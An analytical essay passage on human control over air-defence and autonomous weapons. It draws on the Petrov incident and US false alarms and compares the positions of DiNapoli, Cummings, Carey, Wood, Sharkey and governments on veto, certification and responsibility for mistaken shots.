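Petrov was much less confident than the first row of the table implies. He told the BBC that he thought the odds were 50-50. With the same values of *a* and *b*, he would have reached that figure only if he had put the chance of an attack that night at about 1 in 11 before the siren. That seems too high for someone who considered a surprise attack unlikely. More probably, he gave the computer's "highest" rating more weight than the calculation does, or used a loose figure thirty years later to say he had been unsure.

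This kind of reasoning could help an operator with ten seconds to decide, because she can do most of it before her shift. If she knows that four friendly aircraft are due back within the hour, she can be more suspicious of a missile label without looking anything up. But her expectations have to be correct. Wrong expectations misled both the Gettysburg's crew and the officers on the Stark.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

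Petrov's rule about the number of missiles would not have exposed an earlier American alarm as false. On 9 November 1979, screens at three command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden writes that missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post left without the president. Somebody had accidentally loaded a realistic training tape into the computer that ran the warning programs. The tape showed the kind of attack officers expected, so the size of the attack gave them no reason to doubt it.

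Senior officers at the three posts found the mistake by following a procedure. They held a conference, reviewed the raw data from the warning satellites and asked the radar stations what they could see. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected an attack, and the officers cancelled the alert within minutes.

The National Security Archive reports that a call about the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that it was false. Forden says the alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., an odd time for Brzezinski to be asleep, so one account may include details from a different alarm.

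On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the screens show random numbers of missiles. The count went from two to none to 200, and different command posts did not always show the same figure. Many officers took this alarm less seriously, but they still held the conference and found nothing in the raw data.

In both cases, the error arose between the sensors and the screens, so checking the sensors' own data exposed it. A battery crew could make a similar check only if the console showed the measurements behind the computer's label and somebody had time to read them. The officers of 1979 and 1980 also did not need Petrov's doubts, because a procedure that requires people to check separate data can work even if everyone in the room believes the alarm.

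### Why the successes are famous

The history of nuclear alarms tends to leave out mistakes, because an officer who wrongly confirms an alarm is soon corrected by a superior and forgotten. The well-known shoot-downs have the opposite bias, since they leave out cases in which an operator correctly vetoed a shot. Chatham House examines the Petrov case alongside two others to learn how people make nuclear decisions. All three ended without a nuclear launch, so they can show how good judgement might work but not how often people exercise it.

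Less famous Soviet incidents make the lower levels of command look less dependable. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the warning computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and did not tell his superiors. The computer's alarm about a missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a similar alarm followed when a crew used an American missile's path for calibration and a system treated it as real.

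Podvig describes an incident that comes closer to giving a success rate. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. This is better evidence than Petrov's case because it includes the failure as well as the successes. The result is encouraging, although the officers may have consulted each other and Podvig does not say how long they had. But a failure rate of about one in thirty would be worrying where a single crew can fire by itself.

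Petrov's explanation also weakens the general argument. He told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. He may have been wrong about them, but if he was right, the outcome depended on who was working that night, and a safety system should not rely on that.

### A reprimand for the logbook

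The army reprimanded Petrov a few days later, by his account for mistakes in the logbook and not for his decision. RFE/RL reports that his superiors questioned him intensely, praised him and promised him a reward that never came. They later reassigned him, and he retired early. Petrov thought the system's faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Forden and colleagues write that he believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat because the alternative was to admit that the army had rushed flawed equipment into service.

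PIR Center notes that Petrov gave different reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health, the logbook and the search for a scapegoat. It claims that the army actually discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission. It offers no document to support this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his statement that he kept silent for ten years.

If Petrov was right about the investigators' motive, he was in a mild version of Elish's moral crumple zone. But according to a semi-official history cited by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the system's chief designer also faced criticism, in a "stern conversation" with the minister of defence. Petrov may also have deserved his reprimand, since keeping the log was part of his job and entirely within his control. Nobody has published the investigators' reasons.

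Petrov said that nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack. An officer who agreed with the computer would have been wrong, but he might have had a tidier logbook and an easier investigation. The next officer on duty could reasonably have concluded that it was safer for him to pass an alarm on. The same could happen at a battery if investigators ask more questions about a shot that an operator stopped than about one she approved. A correct veto is also harder to defend when nobody can prove what would have happened without it. Petrov had proof within half an hour, when no missiles arrived.

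### When a veto resembles Petrov's decision

Petrov could have been wrong without immediately causing a disaster. If he had wrongly confirmed the attack, several levels of command could still have rejected his report. If he had wrongly called it false, the radars should have detected the missiles later, and the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after the first explosions. By contrast, a weapon operator's mistake can be final within seconds, whether she shoots down a friendly aircraft or lets a missile through.

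A veto at a battery would therefore need time for information from a separate source to arrive and somebody else who could still correct a mistake, both of which Petrov's superiors had. Slow targets make both easier. In the earlier invented example of a time budget, the operator had 18 seconds to decide about a missile flying at 300 metres per second. With the same radar, interceptor and procedures, she would have more than five minutes for a drone flying at 50 metres per second. She could call headquarters, wait for another radar's reading and compare the track with the flight schedule. If a second battery nearer the drone's target could still shoot it down, a mistaken veto might do no harm.

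A short-range ballistic missile leaves the operator no time for a correction, and there is usually no second battery to provide one. What she already knows could still make her doubt a false label, especially if there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the area. During a missile attack, however, the same reasoning would favour firing.

The operator also has to be able to get an answer from the separate source. Petrov reached the army's command centre by telephone, while the operator who shot down Flight PS752 says nobody answered his call. An army that cites Petrov to defend its own operators' veto should be able to say whom they can ask and show from drills that the answer arrives before the interceptor has to launch.

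## Keeping a human veto or admitting that the weapon is autonomous

If drills show that no outside answer reaches an operator in time, an army could stop claiming that she judges each shot and call the weapon autonomous. The new name could change which reviews the weapon has to pass, whether a future treaty would prohibit it, and what a board of inquiry expects of the operator, even though the radar, the classification rules and the ten seconds she has to veto a shot would stay the same.

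Some governments and lawyers want to keep human judgement or control over such weapons and make it more than a formality. Other writers would accept that the machine picks the target and hold people responsible for what they decided beforehand. Campaigners want to prohibit weapons that leave a person only a short veto.

### What American policy already calls autonomous

The US Department of Defense regulates these weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, quotes two of its definitions in *The End of the Loop* (2026). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons, which let someone stop an engagement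 before the damage becomes unacceptable, as a type of autonomous weapon.

| Category | What the operator does | Equivalent at a missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, possibly from the computer's proposals | Management by consent |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | May stop the engagement | Management by exception |
| Autonomous without supervision | Nothing after activation | Automatic fire with nobody able to stop it |

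The American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depend on whether a person has to act before the weapon fires, not on how well that person can judge the target. A Patriot battery in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous, even though its operator has a veto. In semi-automatic mode it counts as semi-autonomous, even if the operator approves every shot without checking the target.

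The US Defense Department requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before it develops or fields them. Its directive exempts from this review operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets, and exempt weapons still have to pass testing and a legal review. Most air and missile defences could qualify, so openly calling them autonomous would change little under American rules.

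The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials often describe this as a promise that a human will always be in the loop, but *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) points out that this has never been the department's policy. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, May 2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, still treats the 2023 version of the directive as the foundation of American policy. It says operators must be able to intervene and override when necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, since that includes weapons needing no further intervention.

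### Keeping human judgement

The case for the veto starts from the law. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued in 2018 that decisions to kill and destroy must stay with people, because people are the ones who apply the law and must obey it. The ICRC's 2017 criteria for human control include supervision and the ability to intervene. On this view, an operator with ten seconds and no information has a defective job that should be improved rather than abolished.

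However, armies may not give the operator time to think. According to a post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an operator can be insubordinate by acting too slowly or break the laws of war by thinking too little. The post predicts pressure for faster approvals until machines in effect make some of the lethal decisions, with soldiers "forced to become responsible for actions that are not their own".

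American officials' statements have moved in this direction. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that the military had no authority to leave the human out of the loop. By 2024, Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief artificial intelligence officer, no longer thought it possible to have a person in the loop for every autonomous decision.

The US government still insists on human judgement but rejects a fixed standard for it. According to Mako and Al-Thani, it argues that existing law already requires judgement when a commander distinguishes civilians from combatants, weighs the harm to civilians and takes precautions. It also argues that no single threshold could suit every weapon, since an anti-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input than an explosive drone searching for a target in a city. The government adds that fixed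 standards could handicap its forces against enemies who follow none, and that commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain accountable.

This flexibility is useful because a rule written for bombers does not suit a ship under missile attack. But "appropriate" sets no minimum for the time or information an operator gets. After a wrong shot, an army could say that ten seconds was appropriate for the threat and also that the operator remained responsible. Mako and Al-Thani themselves warn that the standard could become "more formal than substantive", and suggest minimum procedures for review and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

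### DiNapoli's three stages of control

DiNapoli wants the department to drop the term "the loop" and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. He objects that the loop's boundaries are arbitrary. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The term also sets no minimum for what the person contributes, so someone asleep at the controls still counts as in the loop.

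His example of the problem is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A former operator wrote that the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the incoming projectile, and that this role is near the limit of what people can react to.

DiNapoli calls control meaningful if a person can understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can do this when they design and test the system, operate it, or supervise it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. A C-RAM in fully automatic mode can therefore be under meaningful control, because engineers who studied the data decided in advance what counts as a threat. He compares them to a father who has taught his own child to stop at the road but has to grab the hand of a neighbour's child. In a footnote, he says his arguments apply equally to missile defence.

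So DiNapoli defends human control without defending the short veto. Three of the four earlier definitions he compares require the ability to intervene. He rejects that requirement as out of step with practice, since at least 30 countries use autonomous or semi-autonomous defences. Their use is weak evidence against the requirement, because many such systems, including Patriot, do let an operator intervene but don't give her enough time to do it well.

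One of DiNapoli's other arguments fits his definition badly. He imagines an armed drone following enemy fighters down a street. An attack now would be lawful but would kill some civilians, while an attack one block later would kill none. DiNapoli thinks a human might have waited, and concludes that war needs people who can recognise the humanity of the other side. But only a person watching the attack could decide to wait, and his definition would accept control by an engineer who tested the software years earlier in place of control by the operator.

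To show who would be responsible for a mistake, he imagines that a commander orders a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian instead. If the description was wrong or too broad, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, it may lie with the designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, it may lie with those who trained the operators. He accepts that responsibility can be hard to establish without good records. The example also shows that investigators can use his standard to decide where to look, but the standard does not by itself ensure that anyone is held to account, as he claims it does.

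### Certifying the weapon

Cummings, whose work on moral buffers concerned the operator, later proposed relying less on the operator's judgment in the moment. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she draws on her experience as a Navy fighter pilot to argue for "meaningful human certification". She doubts that people have meaningful control when they release a weapon 4,000 miles from its target, or when they must decide whether to abort it under stress and with too much information. In her view, people control offensive weapons best by deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

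Cummings's proposal has two layers. At the strategic layer, a person certifies that the target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed service that buys the weapon have to prove that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks a Tomahawk aimed at a well-mapped building already meets this test. She did not think any weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets could meet it in 2019, when a vision system could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side. If a weapon ever did prove better than people, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it.

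The proposal concerns offensive weapons and needs some adapting for air defence. Cummings regards Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as mainly automated rather than autonomous, because they follow clear rules instead of reasoning under uncertainty. A planner can certify a building as a target days in advance, but nobody can do this for an incoming missile. A commander could still certify that the battery may fire automatically at a certain type of track, in a certain area, for a certain time.

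The test at the design layer would have to be large. Suppose crews mistake 1 friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile, and a computer labels *n* friendly aircraft in a row correctly. Testers can rule out an error rate of *q* or more, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, if

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Testers need 299 trials without a mistake to show that the computer is better than the crews, and 2,995 to show that it is ten times better, with fewer than 1 error in 1,000. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the army will use the battery. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq, and certification tests on a range with little friendly traffic could easily have missed that. Cummings accepts that engineers do not know how to predict how machine-learning systems will perform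 in conditions new to those systems.

If a certified weapon makes a mistake, investigators would ask who approved the target and who vouched for the design. Cummings would end American manufacturers' protection against claims over battlefield accidents, so that companies could be held liable for the design. That would address the complaint that liability stops at the operator.

### Limits on a map

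Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, draws on the war in Ukraine in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an August 2026 guest post for the Lieber Institute. He argues that approving each attack requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that jamming and the number of drones often remove all three. When an operator approves a machine's targets in seconds, he writes, the approval often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

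Under his plan, testers first rate a weapon for each program it can run. A program sets the kinds of target the weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how far it may act alone. The commander then divides the area of operations into cells, classifies the risk in each, and sets a limit on autonomy that expires at a fixed time. The weapon carries the map and a clock, so it can change programs at a cell boundary without waiting for a message. If a limit expires, the weapon switches to its most restrictive mode.

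The boundaries are only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Suppose a drone's position error can grow by 20 metres a minute once jamming cuts off satellite navigation. After ten minutes the drone could be 200 metres from its calculated position, so it should not attack by itself in a cell that ends 150 metres from a hospital. Carey accepts that navigation drifts and would refuse certification wherever the uncertainty is larger than the cell allows for.

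A similar limit could apply to an air defence battery. A commander might permit automatic fire at tracks from the west between two and four in the morning, when no friendly aircraft are due, and require approval for any track in the civilian corridor to the east. But a limit based on the target's position would have failed for Flight PS752, because the launcher's misaligned display would have put the airliner in the wrong cell. The launcher was beside an open international airport, and a limit based on that location would not have depended on the display.

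Carey says naval commanders already work somewhat like this, because the captain of an Aegis ship selects among preset doctrines instead of approving every intercept. But the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, both Aegis cruisers, personally decided on their mistaken shots, so setting limits in advance does not always replace the last-minute decision.

After a wrong attack, investigators could ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly, whether the weapon's rating was honestly obtained, and whether the limit suited the operation. These are better questions than what an operator noticed in ten seconds, because each concerns a recorded choice that somebody had time to consider. But decisions at this earlier stage could become just as rushed. Carey would welcome machine-drafted maps, reviewed by a human, once machines classify cells better than people do. An officer who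 had to approve 400 machine-drafted cells in an hour would have nine seconds for each. The plan therefore depends on Carey's condition that the cells stay few enough for a person to deliberate over.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, defends the more extreme position that people can meaningfully control a weapon they can neither guide nor stop after they deploy it. His argument depends on what they do before deployment, when they can limit the weapon's range, ammunition and running time, choose where and when it operates, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

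In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A careful soldier would keep it out of farmland, or use it at night when no farmers are working. If it still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the soldier controlled the weapon in the same sense as someone who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters and kills a civilian he did not know was there. Neither controls the outcome completely, but in both cases the weapon carried out a person's decision. *Meaningful human command* (2023) takes a related approach, proposing "advance control directives" that people would draw up before deployment.

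Wood argues that people can control a weapon even if it doesn't respond to their moral reasons, which some philosophers think it must. A thermostat follows its owner's setting but cannot detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room. If the owner forgets to change the setting, he has failed his visitor, but he has not lost control of the thermostat. No law requires a weapon to understand reasons, because the people who use it are supposed to do that.

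He then distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. A weapon extends the will of someone who understands it, sets its limits and accepts the risk. People can offload their will to a computer that recommends targets, even if they approve every strike, because those who simply defer to it stop making moral choices.

On Wood's account, a Patriot operator who approves each shot because the computer proposed it may therefore have less meaningful control than a commander who carefully limits the area and then lets the battery fire by itself. This conclusion is odd but plausible, though it depends on the commander's care. A commander who switches to automatic mode because the system has a good reputation is also offloading his will, several hours earlier than the operator would.

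Wood's idea of control is also rather thin. He writes that someone who blindly fires a gun into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using it negligently. Control in this sense helps to decide who should be held responsible for the shot, but it doesn't ensure that anyone used the weapon well. Wood assumes that the people involved act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn during an operation, and says that he is not making a positive case for using autonomous weapons.

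### Refusing the short veto

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, rejects weapons that give the operator only a short time to veto a shot. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sorts human control into five levels.

| Level | How the weapon selects a target | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting an attack | Ideal |
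| 2 | The computer lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | The computer selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The computer selects a target and a person has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The computer selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws on psychology to argue that a short veto period leaves little room for doubt. Time pressure makes people rely on quick, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt, fits scraps of evidence into a story, favours existing beliefs and ignores missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy until someone notices the wolf attacking his goats. Sharkey adds that a weapon which attacks unless someone objects reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians.

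By rejecting level 3, he also rejects management by consent, including Patriot's semi-automatic mode. His evidence is an experiment by Cummings in which people supervising Tomahawk missiles became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. That is a reason to be wary of approval, but it hardly shows that approval can never work. An operator with five minutes and a second radar could deliberate about a single proposed target at least as well as someone picking from a long list in a hurry. His example for level 4, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, is also imperfect. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the battery that hit the F/A-18 may have fired without anyone deciding to.

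The Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, seeks a treaty that would keep the use of force under meaningful human control and ban weapons that cannot meet that standard or that target people. Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, argued in 2016 that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". A nominal veto would satisfy neither demand. Human Rights Watch had already argued in 2012 that a weapon with very limited human supervision is effectively out of the loop.

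Wood objects that defining human control as control over each attack would also ban anti-missile defences that armies have used for decades, and calls such definitions bans in disguise. The attack on USS Stark, whose automatic gun was on standby, shows the danger to a ship without an active automatic defence. If several missiles arrive together, nobody can deliberate about each. Wood also notes that in law an "attack" can mean an operation made up of many strikes, so a demand for control over individual attacks is less clear than it sounds.

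Supporters of a prohibition can reply by narrowing it. *Meaningful human command* notes that the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would not by itself prohibit a gun that shoots down missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, under which the human control required by law depends on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. One rule might allow management by exception if a missile is heading for a ship in the open sea and no civilian or friendly aircraft is nearby, and require a person's approval otherwise.

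But an exception for missiles can depend on the computer's classification of the target, which may be wrong. The Patriot computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that allowed automatic fire at missiles would have allowed that shot. The exception would be safer if it depended on something the crew could establish without the label, such as whether the airspace was closed.

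### Who would answer for the same wrong shot

Suppose a battery in automatic mode mistakes an airliner for a cruise missile. The operator has ten seconds and no sign that the label is wrong, and she does not use her veto. Her commander had placed the battery next to an air corridor, and its testers had never tried it on airliners in a steep climb. The table shows where investigators would look under each approach.

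| Approach | Operator | Commander | Designers and testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the veto | Has to explain why she did not stop the shot | Answers for the mode and for the time and information he left her | May escape attention |
| DiNapoli's stages of control | Answers if she could understand the system and shape the outcome | Answers for the mode and the place | Answer for the missing test |
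| Certification and maps | Does not answer for approving the target | Answers for permitting automatic fire there | Answer for the certificate |
| Prohibition of short vetoes | Should not have been in this position | Answers for using a prohibited weapon | Answer for supplying one |

Openly calling the weapon autonomous could therefore take some blame off the operator. The driving experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest the same: participants blamed a machine more when its partner was another machine than when a human could have prevented the crash. An army could also keep the operator's stop button without treating every shot she fails to stop as one she approved. She could then still catch an occasional mistake, which she couldn't do if the army removed the veto to be honest about the veto's weakness.

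The main weakness of moving responsibility earlier is that institutions seldom punish the people who made the earlier choices. DiNapoli recounts that after the collision of the USS John McCain, the Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer who had trained sailors on the navigation system, while the system's developers faced no known consequences. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made the operators' errors more likely, and in a later investigation the Navy admitted that designers tend to add automation to save money without considering its effect on operators.

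Carey would reply that a map with an author, a time and an expiry date makes responsibility easier to trace, and Cummings replies that companies without indemnity would have to take the cost of a mistake seriously. Both replies are reasonable, but a signature only identifies who signed. That person could be a junior officer who drew the cell from poor intelligence on a colonel's orders, and he might then become the new crumple zone. To prevent that, investigators would have to ask how much time, information and authority the signer had, just as they should for an operator.

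Critics of autonomy worry, conversely, that without an operator's approval nobody will be to blame. Carey and Wood both answer that the commander who deploys a weapon remains responsible for deploying it. That is convincing if he ignored a busy air corridor. But if he checked the traffic, the testers did their work well and nobody could have foreseen the failure, then nobody may deserve blame. It would be unfair to blame an operator with a nominal veto, because she deserves no more blame than the others. The victims' families would still have a claim to an explanation and compensation, which a state can owe even if no individual is guilty. An officer who had accepted the blame in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, could also answer for the shot, though their proposal raises difficulties.

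### Where governments stand

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, the group adopted the principle in 2018 that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Almost every position described here fits that principle, which may be why governments could agree on it. The group's draft text now refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" rather than meaningful human control. Wood suggests that some states had come to see the older phrase as too political.

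Mako and Al-Thani report that at the session of 2–6 March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard in one of these two forms, covering a weapon's whole life from design to use. The United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which would suit a commander who honestly relies on a well-tested computer. The difference could matter to an operator with ten seconds to decide. A requirement of control raises the question of whether she could have changed the outcome, while it is easier to claim that she acted with good faith and care even if she could not.

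Britain's position has become less definite. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* notes that the ICRC recorded in 2014 that British policy was to keep weapon systems under human control at all times. In 2021 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the country did not use lethal systems without "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves more room for interpretation. Carey reports that the armed forces minister has more recently argued both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". A commander could follow both instructions only if told when the exception applied.

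The Geneva group is due to give its recommendations to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. Members decide by consensus, so the United States could keep a binding standard out of the treaty even if most of the others want one.
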